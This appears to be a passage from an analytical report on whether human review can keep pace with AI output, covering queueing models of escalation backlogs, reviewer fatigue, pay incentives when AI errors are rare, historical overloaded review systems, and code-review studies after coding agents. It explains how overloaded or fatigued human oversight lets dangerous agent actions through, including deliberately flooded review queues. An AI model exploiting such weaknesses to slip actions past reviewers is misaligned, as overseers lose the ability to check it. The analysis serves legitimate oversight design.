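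If the bad period is one eight-hour day in each five-day week, the team ends that day with 720 unreviewed items. It has spare capacity on the other four days, and would look overstaffed to anyone who judged it on one of them, but in those four days it can clear only 640 of the items. The remaining 80 carry over to the next week, and after 50 weeks the backlog is 4,000 items, or about 67 hours of work.

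Adding reviewers or repairing the AI faster would fix this. If bad periods took up less than about 18% of the time instead of 20%, the required rate would fall below 60. However, the boundary depends on a judgment about which items need a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three different reviewers and label 125 actions of a coding agent. The cautious reviewer considered 80 of them too risky to run without approval, and the pragmatic one 38. The same team could therefore be well inside the boundary under the pragmatic standard and far outside it under the cautious one.

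### A stable queue can still be too slow

As Bartolucci and Vivo note, stability is a condition on the average load, and a condition on waiting time is stricter. In the example the gap between the two is huge. The table keeps the one bad day a week, has reviewers take items in order of arrival, and leaves out random variation within each day, which would make the waits longer:

| Team capacity per hour | Utilization | Backlog after the bad day | Items that wait over an hour |
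|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.95 | 680 | 83% |
| 80 | 0.78 | 560 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 400 | 44% |
| 134 | 0.46 | 128 | none |

All four teams have stable queues. But if people have only an hour to undo an action, the first team opens five cases in six too late, and only a team with more than twice the average required capacity opens them all in time. The length of the bad periods matters as much as their share of the time. If they lasted six minutes in every half hour, the team of 65 would build up a backlog of only eight or nine items, and the longest wait would be about eight minutes.

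*SARC* requires every escalation rule to keep the expected wait within the reversibility window. If no operator can handle the case in time, the system treats the action as denied. The framework's author, Gaston Besanson, argues that allowing the action instead would make the oversight meaningless under load.

His example is an AI agent that places purchase orders. Any order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager's decision. The simulated team has two operators, who take an average of six minutes per case and are busy 42% of the time. Under the M/M/c assumptions that *SARC* uses, the average wait is under 80 seconds, so the team passes the test easily. Yet about a quarter of these orders would get no decision within ten minutes, because nearly a fifth of reviews take longer than that on their own and some orders have to wait before their review starts. A safer test would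 include review time as well as waiting time, and would limit the share of late decisions, since the average wait can be short even when many decisions are late.

Denial by default is one way to avoid Wang and Rachev's dilemma. Requests that wait too long are denied and leave the queue, so the backlog stays finite and no unreviewed action goes ahead. But this harms people whose legitimate requests expire, and it is safe only where doing nothing is safe. If an agent asks permission to isolate a hacked computer, automatically denying the request may be the worst possible response.

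### A cruder inequality

In *Flow-by-Flow* (August 2026), Naito writes his capacity condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time per item, and C is the reviewer time available. This means utilization must not exceed 1. In the running example, 62 items arrive each hour and each takes one minute of the team's time, so reviewers need 62 minutes in every hour and have 60.

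The inequality has no backlog, randomness or reliability states. A manager who filled it in on a normal day would get 40 ≤ 60 and see no problem. The team of 65 also satisfies it while opening most of its cases more than an hour late. Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The inequality does have the advantage of treating L as a separate quantity that people can measure and watch, whereas Wang and Rachev assume that the average review takes equally long in good periods and bad. If cases in bad periods took 20% longer, the load in the example would be 68 minutes an hour instead of 62 for the same number of items.

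Naito also explains why an institution may not notice that it has passed this threshold. The institution sees only the number of errors its reviewers find, which can stay the same while the number they miss grows. If a share p of V outputs contain errors and reviewers detect a share d of those, they find Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). Suppose 1,000 outputs arrive, 5% are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They find 40 and miss 10. If the volume doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, they still find 40 but miss 60.

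### Reviewers who tire

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right and never tire, and they suggest adding fatigue next. Turan adds it for the 125 coding-agent actions, which he selected to be hard and labelled for risk himself. A software guard scores each action, lets it run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise asks a person. The person catches every dangerous action among the first C cases she reviews. After that, her reliability drops by two percentage points with each case until it reaches 20%.

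With C at 25, 57% of dangerous actions get through if the guard escalates everything, and 42% get through at the best setting, which escalates 64% of actions. With C at 50, 39% get through if the guard escalates everything, and 22% at the best setting, which escalates 72%. Escalating more actions can therefore reduce safety, because the reviewer spends her attention on harmless cases and has little left when a dangerous one arrives. Turan says that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers of AI agents.

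Turan measures capacity in cases per session, while a service rate is measured in cases per hour, so a team can stay within one limit and exceed the other. A reviewer who finishes ten cases an hour sees 80 in an eight-hour day. On Turan's curve with C at 25, she would catch only about 65% of the dangerous ones, however short her queue. Turan also notes that a hostile party can flood a review queue on purpose, so capacity that is enough for ordinary demand may not be enough for safety.

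The idea of sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, a reviewer's accuracy rises as she warms up and then falls as she tires. In one version it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and sinks towards 50%. The AI counts the cases it has sent her and uses that count in deciding whether to send another. This approach beat methods that assume constant accuracy, although all the reviewers in the tests were simulated. The warm-up phase implies that a reviewer can also get too few cases to do her best work.

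Fatigue may slow people down as well as make them less accurate. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009) studies a queue, loosely inspired by human operators, in which service times depend on the server's current condition. A simple rule for when to release the next task keeps that queue stable at the highest arrival rate that any rule could handle. So the order and timing of tasks can affect how much work a team completes, which an inequality with a fixed C can't represent.

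Reviewers' attention depends on more than the number of cases, however. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve so many prompts from an agent that they stop looking at what they approve. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversee AI agents said that a failure could make them start checking actively again. If failures keep people alert, a more reliable AI system will have less attentive overseers, even when the workload is light.

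### Paying for attention when errors are rare

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School reach a similar conclusion from economics. In what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, a firm must pay more to keep people checking for the AI's failures as those failures become rarer. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

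Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI errs with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e that the firm can't observe, catches an error with probability q(e) and bears a cost c(e). If the firm pays her R for each correct output, effort earns her something only when the AI has erred. She therefore increases her effort until

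Rp × q′(e) = c′(e)

so the payment that sustains a given effort is proportional to 1/p. In the simplest case, with q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, her effort is Rp. To make her catch half of the errors, the firm has to pay 5 per correct output if the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1% of the time and 500 at 0.1%, although full effort on a task costs her only 0.5. More elaborate pay rules might do better, but Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

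This doesn't always make the final work less safe. Suppose the firm keeps R at 5. If the AI errs 20% of the time, the reviewer makes a full effort and catches every error. If it errs 10% of the time, she catches half, and 5% of outputs go out with an error. At 1% she catches almost nothing, but fewer than 1% of outputs go out with an error. The combined result therefore gets worse as the AI improves from 20% to 10%, then gets better as it improves further. For ordinary errors, the 1% system is clearly better than the 10% system. For rare errors that do enormous damage, 1% may still be far too many, and the reviewer will catch almost none of them.

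The theorem describes a worker who responds only to pay. Real reviewers also have professional pride and may face liability, and the evidence on how strongly the effect applies to them is only indirect. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which fits the theory. But people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, also from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a similar finding from a study of radiologists. Their average performance stayed roughly the same when they used an AI tool that outperformed about three quarters of them on its own. Laziness would not explain that, since a radiologist who simply copied the AI would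 usually have done better.

Yin and colleagues propose planting test items. The firm deliberately makes the AI's answer wrong on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus to reviewers who catch the error. In the simple case above, effort then equals the planted share times the bonus, whatever the AI's own error rate, so a bonus of 10 on 5% of items makes the reviewer catch half of all errors. But the firm must already know the right answers to the planted items, so reviewing them uses capacity without checking any new work. In the earlier example, if 5% of the queue were test items, the required rate would rise from 62 to just over 65 an hour, and the team of 65 would no longer be stable.

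Incentives can't replace skill, which also fades when the AI rarely fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from cases in which the AI fails and lose ability on cases they leave to it. If they lose skill at rate d and learn at rate g, and the AI fails in a share f of cases, they must work a share d/(d + gf) of all cases themselves to keep their skill constant. When g is ten times d, that share is half if the AI fails 10% of the time and 91% if it fails 1% of the time. The paper's extreme case is radiology, where a department that wanted its doctors to stay able to read scans unaided would need them to read more than nine in ten without decisive help from the AI.

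## What happened when older review systems fell behind?

Many of the models above depend on assumed numbers, such as how quickly a reviewer tires. Patent offices, hospitals, drug regulators and courts have worked under heavy loads for decades, and researchers have used their records to test the predictions that reviewers who have to hurry do worse work and that an organization can clear a backlog by hiring.

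### Patent examiners with less time

The cleanest evidence on hurried review comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where the same examiner gets less time per application after each promotion. Examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching earlier patents and publications. Each promotion cuts the hours allotted per application by 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top pay grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

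Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, after which they searched less and granted more. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and the grant rate was 29% higher at one of the highest grades than at one of the lowest. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

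A higher grant rate does not by itself show that examiners are making errors. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent research, points to earlier work which found that experienced examiners grant more patents. But experience grows gradually, while the time allowed per application drops at promotion, so experience does not easily explain a sudden rise in grants at that point. Promotion may also bring looser supervision, and the timing alone cannot rule that out as a cause.

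The patents' later history provides better evidence. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the extra patents seem to contain more mistakes, judging by later challenges in the US and foreign offices' decisions on the same inventions. Applicants rejected by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal, so the additional errors were mostly patents that should have been refused.

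The law explains why rushed examiners err toward granting patents. An application counts as valid until the examiner finds a reason to reject it. The average examination takes 19 hours, and as Frakes and Wasserman point out, an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason will tend to grant the patent. If applicants instead had to convince the examiner in the time allotted, hurry would presumably produce wrongful refusals.

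Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the extra examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million on litigation and the application process. By their estimate, it would be worth the money even before counting the harm that invalid patents do to competitors. Their proposal for The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy programme, also addresses incentives and the number of arrivals. It would raise the fee for examining an application, abolish the fee for issuing a patent, and limit repeat applications, which send the same invention through the queue again.

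### How long can people work faster?

Hospital staff, unlike patent examiners, have some freedom to set their own pace. KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied transporters who made about 17,000 trips moving patients around a US teaching hospital, and the same hospital's heart and chest surgery unit, which admitted 2,740 patients.

Hospital transporters and the surgery unit both sped up when they were busy. A 20% rise in load made transport about 3% faster, and a 10% rise in the surgery unit's occupancy shortened the average stay by about a fifth, or more than two days. A unit can shorten stays by sending patients home too early, but transporters have to cover the full distance, so the transport result suggests that people do work faster under pressure.

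The speed-up did not last. When the surgery unit had been busier than usual for a week, new patients stayed longer. At the average occupancy of 78%, the estimates imply that the current load shortens stays by about a fifth, while the accumulated overwork from a week at 10% above normal lengthens them by almost as much.

Overwork was also associated with more deaths. When the previous week's occupancy was ten percentage points above normal, a patient's risk of dying in hospital rose by about 2.2 percentage points, from an average of 6.8%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 4 points. Current load, separate from overwork, had no significant effect on deaths in hospital. It did lead to earlier discharges, but KC and Terwiesch calculate that these caused fewer than one extra death per thousand patients.

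In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) looked for the point at which load becomes dangerous, using data on 82,280 patients with high-risk conditions such as stroke and pneumonia in 83 German hospitals. Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths until it passed 92.5%, after which deaths rose steeply. About 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above this threshold in their first week, and high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them. The statistical model corrects for doctors discharging healthier patients when beds run short, which leaves sicker patients on the ward.

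Their explanation is that hospitals have several buffers and use them up. Hospitals first fill their spare beds. Managers then order overtime, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations, and staff work harder. Once these buffers run out, people start cutting corners, and stress also causes them to make more mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer lowers her standards a little with every increase in congestion, but a ward can run at 90% for months with no measurable harm, so its managers get little warning of what will happen at 95%.

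Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* describes University of Basel research which found that smaller hospitals reach the threshold much earlier. That fits queueing theory, since a small unit has less room to absorb a chance cluster of arrivals. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found that at the highest occupancy levels, staff can no longer compensate by working faster, and stays lengthen again.

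These findings undermine the basic queue formulas' assumption that the service rate is fixed. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier examples, who can finish 10 items an hour, receives 9.5. Her queue is stable at first, but if weeks at that load slow her to 9 an hour, the backlog grows by half an item an hour and leaves her no chance to recover. A team can therefore become overloaded even when arrivals don't increase.

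Kuntz and colleagues estimated that temporary staff who come in only when occupancy reaches the threshold would cost over 40% less than permanent staff for the same reduction in deaths. They also estimated that neighbouring hospitals could avoid about a third of the deaths due to high occupancy by sharing capacity, either diverting patients or lending each other staff. The whole benefit of sharing comes from lower variability, since it adds no beds and leaves average occupancy unchanged.

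### Buying faster drug approvals

In 1992, new medicines were waiting more than two years for a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To try to shorten the wait, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began to pay for their own reviews, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Similar fees could pay for oversight of AI.

The law did what its sponsors wanted. According to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), an evaluation by the US Congress's auditors, the number of review staff rose from about 1,300 to 2,300 between 1993 and 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. Results for biologics, such as vaccines and blood products, were less clear. Their median approval time varied between 12 and 32 months, partly because few applications arrived each year.

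Some of the new capacity soon went to new obligations. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the FDA's deadlines became shorter, and it also had to meet with companies and answer their requests within set times while drugs were still in development. Fee income fell short of estimates. For standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months.

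Other parts of the FDA lost about 1,000 staff, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace*. The law required the agency to maintain its own spending on drug reviews, and fees could not pay for work on food, medical devices or, until 2002, much of the monitoring of drugs already on sale. So the FDA sped up approvals without a matching increase in its capacity to catch the mistakes that got through.

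It is harder to tell whether there were more such mistakes. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 1.56% of those approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. Those percentages represent about 2 of 128 drugs and 7 of 131, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both periods also came after the law. From the eight years before the law to the eight years after it, the rate rose only from 3.10% to 3.47%, which the FDA said was no real increase.

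In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. The numbers of drugs were again small, and the 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

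FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published another analysis, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. However, difficult applications are likely to take longer, so part of the gap may come from riskier drugs rather than rushed decisions. The FDA also never had to approve a drug to meet the deadline, because it could instead send the company a letter listing the problems it still had to solve. The link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible and worrying, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the patent study, which followed the same reviewers as their time changed.

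### Why more judges did not clear the immigration courts

US immigration courts decide whether the government may deport people. Their backlog kept growing for more than a decade, for two different reasons.

U.S. immigration courts slowed down between 2006 and 2015. GAO's *Immigration Courts* (2017) found that they received about as many cases in 2015 as in 2006, a little over 300,000. The number of judges rose by 17%, from 212 to 247, but completed cases fell by 31% and the backlog doubled. The average judge completed 807 cases in 2015, down from 1,356 in 2006.

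Officials told GAO that new judges complete fewer cases while they learn the job. Judges also postponed hearings more often, and a postponed case takes up court time again, much like rework. The courts could not replace or add judges quickly because hiring was frozen from 2011 to 2014 and recruiting a judge took an average of 742 days. The agency later said it had roughly halved that time.

After 2015 the courts did far more work, but new cases grew faster still. These are the figures in EOIR's *Pending Cases, New Cases, and Total Completions* (2025), from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the agency that runs the courts:

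| Fiscal year | New cases | Completed cases | Pending at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 193,000 | 143,638 | 658,871 |
| 2019 | 547,239 | 277,075 | 1,331,286 |
| 2021 | 244,261 | 115,959 | 1,655,551 |
| 2024 | 1,783,915 | 704,514 | 3,884,956 |

By the end of fiscal 2024 there were 735 judges, almost three times as many as in 2015, and the courts completed nearly five times as many cases. But new cases had risen more than ninefold. At the 2024 pace of about 960 cases per judge, the courts would have needed about 1,860 judges just to stop the backlog from growing.

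Planners could not have known this number in advance. In *Immigration Judge Hiring and Projected Impact on the Immigration Courts Backlog*, a July 2023 report for Congress, Straut-Eppsteiner calculated that 300 more judges would be enough to start shrinking the backlog and 700 would clear it by 2032. With only 300, clearing it would take until 2078, because the courts would have little capacity left after handling new cases. She assumed about 447,000 new cases a year, the average of five recent years, and warned that the number could be far higher. The courts received four times that many in the next fiscal year.

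Immigration courts can't control how many cases they receive, because a different department files them. The Migration Policy Institute's *Breaking the Cycle of Dysfunction at the U.S. Immigration Courts* attributes the backlog's growth after 2021 to record numbers of people at the border, mass asylum filings, and budgets that favoured enforcement agencies over courts. Each additional enforcement officer can create more work for judges, so funding only enforcement lengthens the courts' queue.

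The immigration court backlog finally fell after the number of judges had started to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026) reports 557 permanent judges at the end of 2025, almost a quarter fewer than at the peak, after many resigned, retired or lost their jobs. TRAC (2026), a research group that publishes court records, counted 3.04 million pending cases at the end of September 2026. It had counted 3.7 million two years earlier, according to Roll Call's *Immigration court backlog subsides in second Trump administration* (2025).

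The backlog began to shrink mainly because fewer new cases arrived. TRAC recorded about 560,000 in fiscal 2026, less than a third of the official figure for 2024. The backlog would have shrunk even if the courts had completed only as many cases as in 2024. In fact they completed just over a million, with fewer permanent judges and a few dozen temporary ones.

Nobody has shown whether the faster decisions are worse. In OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (2026), the remaining judges describe pressure to be "deportation judges". According to EOIR's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026), appeals nearly doubled in fiscal 2025 to 99,603, while the appeals board completed only 35,362. By the end of 2025, almost 220,000 appeals were pending, up from about 139,000 at the end of fiscal 2024, so part of the backlog has moved to the appeals board. The rise in appeals might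 reflect more mistakes or just more deportation orders, which judges issued in 84% of the cases they completed in fiscal 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Demand on hospitals, patent examiners and drug reviewers mostly grew slowly. New cases in the immigration courts, however, grew by an average of 28% a year from 2015 to 2024, and the courts did not keep up despite nearly tripling the number of judges. Few older review systems have faced such fast growth, though the US government's database of software vulnerabilities has also fallen behind. The output of AI systems can grow much faster than 28% a year, so hiring more reviewers will probably stop being enough sooner than these cases suggest.

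These older cases may also overstate how hard it is to add capacity. The FDA needed eight years to increase its review staff by 77%, and a new judge took two years to recruit and then needed more time to learn the job. Nobody can copy an experienced examiner, but if AI systems could do the checking well, an organization could add reviewers in minutes by copying them. The copies would tend to miss the same errors, however.

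The older review systems also had outside evidence of their mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman could show that hurried patent examiners made more errors by comparing their decisions with those of foreign offices that had examined the same inventions. Hospitals record deaths, and a dangerous drug eventually harms enough patients for somebody to notice. An organization whose staff check AI output may have no such evidence. It can create some by having other people re-examine a random sample without time pressure, although this takes reviewers away from the queue when they are scarcest.

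## Has human checking kept up with AI-written code and papers?

Software teams have unusually good records of their own checking, because their tools log every change to the code, who reviewed it and how long the review took. A developer submits finished work as a pull request, a bundle of changes that a colleague reads and then approves or sends back. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code with little supervision, have made pull requests far easier to produce. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so activity logs are a better guide.

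### Slower approval at 655 firms

Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton (2026), obtained such logs from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compares firms before and after they adopted coding agents. The November version covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, according to a summary by the software blogger Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

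Because the firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton can use a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measure the change at a firm after adoption and subtract the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or never. If pull requests rise by 50% at the adopter and by 15% at the others, the estimated effect is 35 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed all the firms alike, such as a boom in the industry.

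The design assumes that, without the agents, adopters would have followed the same trend as the other firms. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the security checks, legal approval and small trials involved in buying such tools take an amount of time that has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But the design can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of anything else a firm changed when it adopted them, such as a stricter rule on who may approve code.

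These are the November estimates, as Woodruff reports them:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |

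An issue is a task listed in Jira, a program teams use to track their work, and it counts as resolved once the work is in use. The 13.7% rise in resolved issues is only borderline significant. In the August version, which used data up to March 2026, lines of code rose by 30%, but the effect on resolved issues was indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out a rise above 12%, which is lower than the later estimate. Better agents or more practice might explain the difference, but the sample also changed, from 718 firms to 655, so the two versions don't establish a trend. In August, Chen and Stratton also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide growth in output. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

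With 35.7% more pull requests arriving and each taking 56.1% longer to get approval, Little's law implies that the number awaiting approval rises by a factor of 1.357 × 1.561, or about 2.1. Averages from many firms don't multiply exactly, but the backlog at a typical adopter has probably about doubled. This can happen without overload, since the backlog in the single-reviewer queue doubles when utilization rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

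The firms also added a lot of review capacity, apparently by moving people from writing code to reading it. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on the number of engineers. Review labor grew slightly faster than pull requests, rising about 6% per pull request, but hardly changed per line of code.

That is evidence against the idea that reviewers now read much more closely. Reviews took 58.5% longer, and there were 35.7% more pull requests. If reviewers had worked through each review without a break, they would have needed 115% more labor, but the firms added only 43.4%. Much of the extra time in "active" review was therefore probably spent waiting for the author to answer a comment or fix something.

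New reviewers are also hard to find inside a firm. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A firm with a hundred engineers therefore has many small review queues, each with a few people who can serve it. At the same utilization, waits are longer in a queue with few reviewers than in one with many. A new hire helps only after learning the relevant code.

The data are thinnest on quality. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate is a slight fall. But the study has no data on outages, and it counts only bugs that somebody noticed and reported. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. He also mentions that in one of Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.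 That rule would lengthen reviews even if the code were no worse than before.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 individual developers instead of firms. They combine the developers' public activity on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of which AI tools each one used. They distinguish between autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own.

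Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, which makes them a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI, as a placebo test, and found no sign that adopters were already on a different trend before they adopted. However, anything else that changed in the intervening year can affect the estimates.

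A commit is a saved set of changes, a repository holds the code of one project, and a release is a packaged version for users. With all three kinds of tool combined, activity grew as follows:

| Stage | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of activity before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

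The headline comparison of 180% more commits but only 30% more releases slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers estimated no effect of autonomous agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. Excluding these agents, the comparison is 140% more commits and the same 30% more releases, which is still a very large gap.

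To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, and at infinity either can replace the other completely. At 0.25, if human effort becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a producer minimizing costs uses only about 2.5% less human effort per unit of AI output.

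The consequences are easier to see in a formula. Let X be the output of the previous stage, H the human effort and Y the result, all equal to 1 before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 implies an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If both inputs have equal weight, which is an illustration and not an estimate from the paper,

Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If the amount of code (X) doubles and human effort (H) stays the same, output (Y) rises by 21%. If X grows tenfold, Y rises by 26%, and only more human effort can raise it further. The gain shrinks again at each later stage of the same kind, so a 21% gain falls to about 9% after a second stage. The ceiling of 26% assumes a weight of a half on human effort. With a weight of a fifth, unlimited code would raise Y by 71%.

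Demirer and colleagues infer the elasticity from how the gains shrink, so it isn't separate evidence that people cause the shrinking. "Human effort" also covers more than review. Pull requests grew almost as much as commits, and most of the loss comes after that stage. It could reflect slow review, testing, planning or a fixed release schedule. A team that releases once a month would show no increase in releases, however much it put into each one.

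App store data suggest another limit. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people take a long time to discover them. The data don't yet show which, but faster code review wouldn't help much in either case.

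### Is verification the scarce resource?

Economists had a theory of such bottlenecks before coding agents existed. Michael Kremer in 1993 and Charles Jones in 2011 analysed production in which the stages are complements, meaning that each depends on the others. In such a process, fully automating some stages yields only a limited gain, because the slowest remaining stage, the "weak link", holds back the rest.

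Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that human verification is the bottleneck because its cost falls much less than the cost of automating a task, so the gap widens between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. They also argue that a firm can gain by releasing unverified work, since it keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. The same incentive raises the review threshold when a reviewer's employer pays for only a fraction of the errors that escape review.

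The shift of labor at the firms Chen and Stratton studied fits the theory, because a firm should move people to whatever is scarce. Their five-year projection also fits. In their model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. According to Eastwood, Demirer likewise advises companies to move people to the later stages of development.

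The theory is less convincing as a general law. In the app stores, users' attention seems to be at least as scarce as reviewers' time. The elasticity of 0.25 also describes the tools and working methods of 2022 to 2026. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI systems write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. The two studies do establish that, so far, AI has reduced the effort of writing code far more than the effort of producing finished software.

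### Is slow review a failure or a safeguard?

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents should replace people in reviewing code. It contends that when agents write the code and people must approve it, review capacity becomes the next bottleneck and the approval gives only an appearance of assurance.

Woodruff used to hold part of this view. Two days before he wrote about Chen and Stratton's study, he argued that most teams respond to a flood of AI code by approving it without really reading it. The study changed his mind. In it, pull requests increased and more of them needed revision, but output rose only a little and reported bugs didn't rise at all. He concludes that reviewers are catching the bad code and sending it back, and that the delay is a sign that review is working.

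His conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, so there are now about 19% more pull requests per resolved issue. Reviewers may have rejected the surplus. But agents may instead be splitting the same task into more pieces, or developers may be submitting extra pull requests to fix problems that reviewers missed in earlier ones.

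At another company, human review did become less thorough. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The firm came close to the target after ten months, and the additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones. The load per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved without comment.

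The difference in capacity could explain why the results differ. Chen and Stratton's firms increased review labor at least as fast as pull requests, while at this company each reviewer had to handle twice as many. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts lighter checks when the load on each reviewer grows, but not when capacity grows along with the work. The company's target may also have contributed, because counting approved pull requests gives everyone a reason to approve them.

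Still, an approval without comment is weak evidence of a careless review, because a careful person may have nothing to add if an automated reviewer has already dealt with the small problems. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in later fixes. That is reassuring about ordinary errors, but these measures miss errors that nobody has discovered.

Reviews may also be getting lighter for reasons unrelated to agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. If developers in that comparison group used AI tools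 privately, however, as Demirer and colleagues suspect many do, an effect of AI would look like a general trend.

### What would settle the question

Reviews can get longer even as reviewers lower their standards. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the time a reviewer spends on a draft is proportional to ln(π/π*), the logarithm of the draft's initial risk of error divided by the review threshold. If a typical draft has a 20% risk and the threshold is 10%, review time is proportional to ln 2. If agents raise the risk to 60% and congestion raises the threshold to 20%, review time is proportional to ln 3, which is 58% longer. This matches the increase in active review that Chen and Stratton measured, but the share of these drafts that leave review with an error doubles from 10% to 20%.

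A higher number of comments or rejections is just as ambiguous. In Naito's example, reviewers found as many errors as before but missed six times as many. If the share of flawed work rises along with the volume, reviewers can find more errors and still miss more. If the missed flaws caused visible trouble within weeks, bug reports would rise, but Chen and Stratton saw no rise. Their data would not include a security hole that nobody has found yet.

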